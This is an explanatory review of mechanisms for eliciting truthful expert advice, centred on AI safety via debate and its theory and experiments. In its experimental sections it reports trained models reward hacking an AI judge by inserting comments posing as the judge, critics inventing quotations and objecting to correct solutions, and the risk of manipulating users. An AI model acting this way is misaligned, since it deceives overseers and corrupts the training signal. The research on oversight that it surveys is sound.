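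If the decision maker hires one investigator, she could pay him a bonus whenever she reaches a definite decision. He has a 60% chance of earning it if he looks for only one kind of evidence, but a 48% chance if he looks for both, because she goes back to waiting when he finds both. So he won't look for both, however large the bonus is. A bonus for waiting doesn't work either, since he can earn it by doing nothing.

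She can instead hire two advocates, paying one $50 if she has surgery and the other $50 if she rules it out. When both look, each has a 24% chance of winning, which is worth $12 and covers the $10 cost of looking. An advocate who doesn't look earns nothing.

If each search succeeds only 20% of the time, a single investigator will do both searches for a bonus of about $83. The employer then expects to pay about $27, while two advocates would cost as little as $20. The employer needs neither arrangement if she can count the pieces of evidence and pay for each one.

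### What biased experts reveal

Other models start with experts who already know the facts but want a particular decision. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers experts who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. A patient with one such adviser should assume the worst about anything he leaves out, but to do this she has to know what he could have shown her. She can be more trusting with several advisers, because if she is about to make a mistake and an informed adviser would prefer the right decision, he will show her what is missing. This fails if all her advisers earn more by operating.

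Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that competition can help even when experts offer no proof of what they say. Suppose a patient must decide how much to spend on an operation and how soon to have it. One surgeon wants her to spend too much but has no stake in the timing, and another wants her to hurry but doesn't care about the price. She can ask the first about timing and the second about price, and believe both. The result holds even when the biases are large, but both experts must know the facts exactly, and their biases can't point in the same or exactly opposite directions. It therefore doesn't cover two experts arguing opposite sides of a single yes-or-no question.

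*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI models from competing companies. In a version of its main example, a doctor consults three models, each owned by a different drug company. Each model's score is the patient's health, plus 3 points if the doctor prescribes its owner's drug. If she always prescribes exactly one of the three drugs, the models' average score is the patient's health plus 1, whichever drug she chooses. The average therefore ranks the drugs exactly as she would, although no single model's score does.

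The general condition is that some non-negative weights *wᵢ* and a constant *c* make *w*₁*U*₁ + … + *wₖUₖ* + *c* close to the doctor's utility, where *Uᵢ* is model *i*'s utility. Suppose also that any one model could lead the doctor to her best choice by telling her everything useful. In equilibrium no company gains by switching to such a model, so each already gets at least as much as it would from her best choice. The weighted sum is therefore also at least as high as it would be under that choice. Since this sum plus *c* is close to the doctor's utility, she does nearly as well as she would with her best choice.

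The argument assumes that the companies fix their models' behaviour in advance and that the doctor knows what it is. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who tests all the models and then works only with the best one. Neither approach removes a bias that all the models share. If the doctor could also prescribe nothing, and every company preferred making any sale to making none, the average would favour drugs over no treatment.

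### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them argue before a human judge:

1. Two experts see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which expert gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

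In one example, two experts debate where a judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement answers the one before, so the debate follows a single line of argument rather than covering everything relevant to the choice.

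A sum shows how much work this can save. Suppose an expert claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,300, when the true total is 51,200. The judge has no time to add them all but can look up any one of them.

1. The expert states a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to 51,300.
2. At least one of these totals must be wrong, and the opponent says which.
3. The expert splits that half in the same way, and they continue.

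Each challenge halves the list, so after ten challenges only one number is left. If the expert claims it is 147, and the judge looks it up and sees 47, the expert loses. He could have spread the error over several numbers, but he couldn't have removed it, because his totals had to add up. If his original claim had been true, every challenge would have led to a number that checked out, and the opponent would have lost. So the expert does best to state the true total. A list of a million numbers takes only 20 challenges.

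### How much a debate can settle

To measure the power of debate, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The program can solve the problems in the class P by itself. If one expert can show it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, which include large Sudokus. If two experts can debate for a polynomial number of turns, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

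PSPACE contains all of NP and is believed to contain much more, such as the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A novice can't judge a professional's moves, but if two perfect players play the game out, the novice can answer the question by counting the score.

The difference comes from the opponent's replies. With one expert, the program accepts a claim if some argument *x* passes its check. With two, it accepts the claim only if some *x* passes the check for every reply *y* the opponent could give, and each further turn adds another "for some argument" or "for every reply" to the condition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to check very few points in the debate, a number that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

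The result assumes that both experts play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Their hope that debate will work with real experts depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say only experiments can establish.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

When the disputed claim is a sum, the opponent can find the wrong half by adding up the numbers. But Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest expert can often divide a false claim so that neither side knows which part is false. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

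A simplified version of their first example concerns a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Both experts can use a quick test to learn that it has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest expert claims that it has none, because there is no factor between 2 and some number *X*, and none from *X* up to the square root. One of these statements is false, but an opponent who could always tell which would be able to factor the number, and the security of RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being too hard. If the opponent guesses which statement is false at each of ten such splits, he has one chance in 1,024 of reaching the flaw.

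The dishonest expert can use formal logic to split any false claim *F* into two assertions. He picks an unrelated statement *A* that both experts think is as likely to be true as false, then asserts *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". The first assertion is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true. He can split each assertion similarly, and after ten rounds he has 1,024 assertions, of which exactly one is false.

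An honest argument can look much the same. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 1,024 correct steps. A dishonest opponent can say that one of them is surely wrong, though he doesn't know which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which almost any step she checks turns out to be right. Barnes and Christiano think she could learn to reject the trick with factors. But they saw no general way to distinguish honest arguments from some of the flawed ones that people produced when debating physics problems.

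The honest expert may also be unable to explain how he knows the answer. A surgeon who has seen thousands of scans may recognise a risky eye at once, but an argument that a layperson could follow would be much longer and unlike his own reasoning, so he might not notice a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a principal can trust an argument if the experts could check all of it, or if it would still hold despite a few mistakes. Later protocols build on both ideas.

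### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require one expert to write out every step. The opponent then points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. For the sum, the expert would write down all the running totals, and the judge would check a single addition. The honest side can win with work that grows only as a fixed power of the question's length, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

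The protocol can also handle questions people disagree on. In the paper's example, an expert reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. He leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the expert wins if the share who agree is close enough to his prediction. Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the number of people the judge must ask grows with the square of the conclusion's sensitivity to those errors.

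This protocol needs a complete argument that people could check given enough time. The surgeon who recognises a risky eye from experience may have no such argument. Even when one exists, it can be very long. A claim that splits into ten parts at each of six levels has a million parts at the bottom. The protocol also assumes that the experts can predict human judgments very accurately.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

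Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, don't require anyone to write out the whole argument. They give the two experts different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is "yes". The prover earns a small reward if his answer fits this estimate.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
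3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. He divides that subclaim, and the estimator gives new probabilities. If these show that the earlier one was wrong in the direction he named, the prover gains. If it was wrong in the other direction, he loses.
5. In the last round, a human judgment takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover presents 1,024 subclaims, of which one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, which gives each subclaim about a 99.9% probability of being true. The prover can't find a probability that is wrong by more than a tiny amount, so he gains almost nothing. The prover now has to find a flaw in the estimates, whereas the earlier rules required the opponent to find the false subclaim.

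But a dishonest estimator can say the same about 1,024 true subclaims. Each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1 percentage points, yet he has declared a true conclusion false. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if no subclaim's probability changes by more than *ε*, the conclusion's probability changes by at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small.

For example, suppose a patient accepts that surgery is safe if most of 99 trials support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If a random 17 were wrong, each of the 66 would have a 26% chance of being among them, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she instead required all 99 trials to support surgery, and they did, a single wrong trial would be enough to change the result, so *ρ* would be 99.

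Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover wins if he has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. The estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average even if the argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore safe to use without knowing whether arguments are stable, but it rejects true conclusions that have only unstable arguments. Mathematical proofs are often unstable, and the paper suggests checking them by computer instead. The original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

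The guarantee has weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may be misled about a particular one. The estimator's strategy also depends on the prover's, and the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The first expert splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates *ρ* and wins at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the process repeats until the judge can check what is left.

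If the expert falsely says that 66 of the 99 trials support surgery, a subclaim picked at random from the 66 has at least a 26% chance of being false. If he says that only 50 do, the chance could be as low as 2%, and the opponent can reject the argument as too fragile. With a limit of 4 and three levels of subclaims, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false conclusion. About 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability, even though three levels of 99 subclaims each put 970,299 subclaims at the bottom level.

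The opponent doesn't have to know which subclaims are false, so hiding the flaw doesn't help. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking people questions. Such a protocol needs roughly *ρᵈ* questions when there are *d* levels.

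This guarantee doesn't cover the sum of 1,024 numbers, because one wrong number changes the total. Debate can settle the sum only because the opponent can find the mistake. A designer therefore needs some reason to believe either that opponents can find flaws in the arguments she will hear or that those arguments hold up despite a few.

### Choosing the rules

A designer has to decide whether to assign sides. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have fixed sides because the patient needs someone to look for each kind of evidence. Irving and colleagues let both experts choose their answers, so nobody has to defend a falsehood and training isn't designed to reward deception. If the truth tends to win, an expert whose rival gives a wrong answer does best to give the right one. Free choice is therefore attractive when the experts already know the facts, but assigned sides may be better when they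 have to work to find them.

Under either rule, experts should have to commit to their claims. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI systems, the designer can save a copy of the expert when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, and the copy can't adapt its answer to the rest of the debate.

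Declaring only a winner can also reward overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest expert says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the correct answer the higher probability wins, the dishonest expert wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored the stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, which penalises the dishonest expert heavily when the claim is false.

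How the opponent is scored also matters. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study experts who must learn what persuades the judge. An opponent that tries only to limit its worst-case losses has no reason to object well, because in the worst case the first expert is always right and every objection fails. In one example, a weak opponent of this kind lets the first expert give wrong answers to at least a quarter of the questions on average. Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring the opponent only on the debates it could have won.

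They also describe a problem on which opposed experts can get half the answers wrong even with this correction, while cooperating experts make at most one mistake. But their cooperating experts want to find the truth, and a principal can't simply score experts on whether they find it, because she doesn't know the right answers.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge who decides one small point makes fewer mistakes than one who must evaluate a whole tree of subquestions. If she misreads a random 1% of the 1,024 numbers in a sum, she accepts a false total only about 1% of the time. But if the dishonest expert knows which ten or so numbers she will misread, and how, he can put the whole error into one of them and win every time.

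People's mistakes are often predictable. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. They suggest using several judges, training the judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their 2023 protocol could still work if some questions were judged wrongly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives guarantees for a person who questions a single AI system, but the designer must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

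The judge's mistakes can do more damage during training. Lechner and colleagues consider problems that cooperating experts could learn with at most *d* wrong answers if the judge were perfect. If she misjudges *k* debates, the experts must give a number of wrong answers proportional to *k* × *d* on some of these problems. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels eventually cause only about *k* extra mistakes. The experts do worse because they never see the right answers and have to infer them from the judge's verdicts.

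An expert in training may also discover the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) treats this as the default outcome unless the designer restricts the debaters. Word limits prevented it in that work, but they can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

### When truth has no advantage

On some questions, an honest expert can't say anything useful within the debate's length limit. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studies simple debates in which each argument reveals one fact about the world. Suppose the question is whether the sum of 1,024 numbers is odd or even, and the experts may reveal only ten of them. The sum could still be odd or even depending on the other 1,014, so the judge learns nothing about the answer, and a liar does as well as an honest expert. If the experts can make claims about the totals of whole groups,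 ten challenges settle the question. So the kinds of statement the rules allow can matter as much as the length of the debate.

Debate also doesn't favor the truth if neither expert knows it. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an expert who admits ignorance if he can defend the admission against his opponent. For example, he might say that no trial has followed patients like this one for more than five years, and his opponent could win by producing such a trial. Experts would claim ignorance about everything if judges accepted these admissions too easily, but if judges never accepted them, both experts would have to guess and the patient would choose the guess that sounded better.

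## What experiments on debate have found

Debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues left that question to experiments. In the first experiments, people did both the arguing and the judging. Later ones used language models, and some of the most recent train the models on the judge's verdicts.

### Early experiments

Short debates didn't help people answer questions about a long text in two experiments by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read one argument for each of two possible answers, and their accuracy didn't improve. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counterarguments. Judges who had a few minutes with the text and some quotations from it chose the right answer 74.8% of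 the time. When they also read the arguments and counterarguments, the figure was 72.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with stronger debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Debaters could quote short passages, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. The experimenters compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues to the judge without an opponent and is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

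The opponent mattered because judges found it hard to question a skilled liar. Consultants defending the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistakes in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were about equally accurate in debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). An opponent had less to add because GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges gave the right answer in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong one.

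*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported more success with AI debaters on the same kind of task. After debates, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024) reviewed this work. As the debaters got better at winning, the judges became more accurate, whereas better consultants made them less accurate. But the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, so consultancy was too easy for debate to beat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) therefore used a judge trained to state its confidence accurately, and other models trained to win debates. Debate was still the only method in which more skilful experts made the verdicts significantly more accurate.

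In the successful experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge hadn't, so debate may have helped mainly by putting the right quotations in front of the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. It also clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could see a source text that the judge couldn't, but it had little or no advantage over the judge alone on the other tasks. Khan and colleagues had found much the same in a few tests without hidden text.

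Kenton and colleagues also let the experts choose which answer to defend. The judge believed a lone consultant about as often when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the consultant's mistakes. When the expert faced an opponent, the judge accepted its wrong choices much less often.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

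A patient who can read a surgeon's whole report still has to notice what is wrong with it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this situation using programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. The same model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The consultancy version had no critic.

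Accuracy can make a judge that accepts every solution look better than it is, so Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "right" and "wrong". The F1 score for "right" is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of solutions called right that were right, and the share of right solutions that were called right. The score for "wrong" is calculated the same way. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

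The last two columns below show how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had checked the solution for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
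| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

The first three pairs gained 14 to 16 points from debate, though a simpler prompt for the judge cut the first pair's gain to 7 points. The last two pairs showed no gain beyond what chance could explain.

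Two conditions separate these groups. First, the critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the last two pairs it was no better, so the judge had nothing to gain from its criticism. In all five pairs the strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone isn't enough. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. The judges in the last two pairs tended to summarise the critic's objection as if it were testimony, and they checked less of the work themselves than they did without a critic.

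In the three successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right solutions as before. This helps in training, where accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

Letting the two sides reply to each other did not help. In the successful pairs, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94% to 99% of the time. The judge had little more to learn from the critic after the first message, which already contained the critic's verdict and main reason. A judge that had read that message scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1.

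Elasky and colleagues discuss a less flattering explanation for that close match in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). On the programming problems, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because the critic makes its mistakes on harder problems, but they suspect that judges largely rubber-stamp a critic that happens to be better than they are. A critic with a reason to mislead such a judge could do so easily.

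They also added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. For one of these two, gpt-oss, the judge did just as well when it saw the solution without any defence or critique (0.750, compared with 0.746 for debate and 0.682 for consultancy). The critic had only made up for the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence. A designer should therefore compare debate with having the judge grade the solution alone, as well as with consultancy.

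A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it rewards judges whose verdicts are more evenly balanced. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points for both pairs on the logic puzzles and 8 for the successful pair on code. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that the setup was closer to a grader with an assistant than to a debate, because the critic was free to agree and earned nothing by winning.

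Debate may not be the best arrangement for models that haven't learned to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used questions on which two strong models disagreed. In 10 of 12 conditions, a weak judge did better when the models worked together to resolve their disagreement than when they debated. However, an expert that cares only about its score will cooperate only if cooperation raises that score.

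### People as judges

The weak judges in these experiments stand in for people, who may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). People chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

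Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. The consultancy group's accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group had more room to improve because it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and it finished only a little above that. So debate corrected some mistaken beliefs without making people reliable judges. Groups that combined their verdicts by a weighted vote did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

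Debate didn't consistently help AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. Combining the verdicts of several AI judges didn't help significantly either.

### Training against an AI judge

A judge that does well at first may do much worse once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what persuades it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school mathematics with rewards from a small AI judge. The judge's scores rose sharply, but the model's accuracy on new problems peaked early, and the model learned to fool the judge by adding needless brackets and web-page tags.

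Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests whether a critic can prevent this. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge sets the rewards.) The researchers trained one model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve competition mathematics problems as Alice and criticise the solutions as Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The larger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

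Each debate had three steps:

1. Alice writes a solution, and Bob reads it and writes a critique.
2. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
3. Alice's reward *r* is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25.

The researchers used the true answers to measure accuracy, but not to train Alice or Bob. For comparison, they also trained the model without a critic and, separately, with rewards for matching the true answers.

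| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the judge and the true answers, or about 45% of the gap.

The more important difference appeared after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. Alice had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments after 30% of the training, and nearly all did after 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. That stability is valuable when nobody knows the right answers, because a designer then can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop the training there.

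Bob didn't become honest. He was told to confirm correct solutions, but conceding raises *r* and so lowers his reward, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and when he found none he quibbled about the wording of the problem. The researchers accept this because they want to use only Alice's first answer after training. They think Bob has done his job if no wrong solution can survive his objections, even if some of those objections are false.

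#### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

To test debate with a weaker judge, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob now bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice was allowed a rebuttal, accuracy rose to nearly what the normal judge had achieved without one. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found. Extra rounds therefore seem worthwhile mainly when the judge can't work out the answer alone.

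In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy began much lower, but training brought it back to a similar peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem won votes more easily than defending a mistake. With the weakened judge, they also told Bob to mislead. Alice's peak accuracy stayed about the same, but Bob kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable. The researchers call this a mild test, because a model that follows a prompt to mislead may be easier to correct than one that learned to mislead in training.

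#### Limits on the critic

These results depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. According to the team's blog post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. The limits applied only to what the judge could see, so Bob could still reason privately at any length.

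Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for any criticism he might make. If he can get a correct solution rejected, she earns little for it and learns less from being right.

Other remedies did worse than simple training with the judge. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster when it compared two of her solutions. Making her number her steps lowered her peak accuracy and led to worse exploitation later. The gradient regularisation in the school-mathematics experiment, which adds a penalty based on how steeply the training objective changes as the model changes, was more successful. A weaker judge with regularisation gave results as good as a stronger judge without it. Nobody has yet compared gradient regularisation with debate on the same task.

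The DeepMind team also noticed that models learned to exploit the judge faster when they were trained on a smaller set of problems. The team suggests that the mathematics differs from one question to the next but the judge's weaknesses may be much the same, so a model could learn a trick on a few questions and use it on all of them.

### Why the results disagree

Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a proposer and a critic against a weaker judge, on mathematics problems. According to the DeepMind paper, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse.

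DeepMind's researchers attribute the difference to the models' starting points. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training, and its solutions were easy to judge. The DeepMind team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues weakened their model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind's own model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

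This explanation makes sense given how the critic earns its reward. If 95% of solutions are correct and the judge is accurate, a critic that objects only to real mistakes can win at most 5% of its debates. To win more, it has to get correct solutions rejected. If only 65% are correct, the same critic can win up to 35%. A critic therefore has more to gain from looking for real mistakes when the problems are harder.

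But word limits may matter just as much. DeepMind's critic also overwhelmed the judge until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, so the two teams' critics may have been more alike than their results suggest. No experiment has yet varied the model's starting skill, the difficulty of the problems and the word limit separately.

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment also questioned whether the critic needs to learn at all. It replaced training with best-of-*N*, a procedure that needs less compute. A model writes many solutions, and the experimenters favour those that the judge scores highly. For example, if they repeatedly draw ten times at random, with replacement, from 50 solutions and keep the best, the top solution's chance of being chosen rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. They can select critiques in the same way, favouring those that most lower the judge's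 score.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but selecting the strongest critiques made almost no further difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

DeepMind, by contrast, found that critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. The most likely reason for the difference is that best-of-*N* chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so it can't teach a model a trick that works on every question. Training can, so a model in training may learn to beat a critic that never changes. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main tests and couldn't rule out a small benefit from stronger critiques. Its result is a good reason to try a fixed critic first, since that critic doesn't have to be trained alongside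 Alice, but not to assume that the critic will keep working through long training.

### A check before using debate

A designer can find out fairly cheaply whether debate is likely to help. She needs questions like the ones she cares about, but with known answers. For medical advice, these might be about the results of trials that neither the judge nor the debaters have seen. She can then take four measurements:

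1. How well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones alone.
2. How well the critic does the same. If it is no better than the judge, debate probably won't help.
3. How well the judge does after reading the critic, and whether it checks the critic's claims or just repeats them.
4. How well the judge does when the critic is wrong.

The first three follow from the audit that Elasky and colleagues recommend in an earlier version of *When does debate help a weak judge?*. The audit is a promising rule of thumb, but they based it on only five pairs of models. The fourth matters most when the critic earns a reward for winning, because a critic with that incentive will sometimes argue for falsehoods.

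Training also makes the second measurement less useful. A critic that earns 1 − *r* learns to object to nearly everything, so the fact that it objects gives the judge almost no information, and the judge has to decide whether each objection is sound. The designer should therefore repeat the third and fourth measurements during training, using the current critic. A steady fall in the judge's accuracy is a sign that one of the players has learned to exploit the judge.

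A developer can also look for the judge's weaknesses before paying to train a model with it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes known ways of fooling AI judges and predicts which of them a model will learn to use against a given judge, so that the developer can reject a bad judge.

### Questions without right answers

All the training results above come from tasks with answers that a computer or a reference solution can confirm, unlike the patient's question about surgery. Even in mathematics, when researchers trained DeepMind's critic, Bob, using the true answers, he learned to recognise wrong solutions but made slow progress at convincing the judge. A persuasive falsehood could have a larger advantage in advice about surgery, where a weak argument is harder to expose.

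The DeepMind team suggests measuring progress on such questions with a stronger AI judge that is not used in training. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not tricks that fool both.

Another difficulty, which Michael raises in his talk, is that a debater has to know what the principal values before it can tell which arguments are relevant, and principals differ. One patient may care most about driving at night and another about cost, but debaters trained to persuade an average judge could give both the same advice. A patient could tell the debaters what matters to her, but she may not know until she has thought about it, and the debaters could influence what she decides. Michael proposes experiments in which an AI system helps people work out what they want, and they later say whether they understand it better than before. He acknowledges that a system could manipulate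 people into saying they do.

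## Rewards that depend on what other experts do

The judge in DeepMind's debate training was weaker than the model it scored but had no stake in the answers. Bergemann and colleagues study an overseer with its own preferences, and ask how much power over the expert the principal should give the overseer.

### A weaker overseer

Suppose a surgeon has to choose the setting for a laser. The right setting, *θ*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only he can measure it. Left alone, he chooses *θ* + 0.4, so his bias is 0.4. The clinic's manager can't measure *θ* but knows the surgeon's exact bias from experience. The manager is biased too, and would like the setting to be *θ* + 0.1. The patient's loss is the square of the distance between the setting and *θ*.

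| What the manager may do | What happens | Patient's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the surgeon's choice or impose 0.5 | The manager approves, and he chooses *θ* + 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Limit the settings he may use | The manager forbids anything above 0.8 | 0.088 |
| Set his score | The manager deducts 0.6 times the setting, and he chooses *θ* + 0.1 | 0.01 |

If the patient ignored the surgeon and always used 0.5, she would lose 1/12, or about 0.083. So with either of the cruder instruments, she would do better without an expert.

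The manager approves the surgeon's choice because it is only 0.3 above what the manager wants, a loss of 0.09, while imposing 0.5 would give the manager a loss of 0.093. The patient would have rejected the surgeon's choice. She would also have set a stricter limit, at 0.6, and lost only 0.075. A score works better because it lowers the surgeon's choice by the same amount whatever he measures, so the patient still benefits from everything he knows and loses only the square of the manager's bias.

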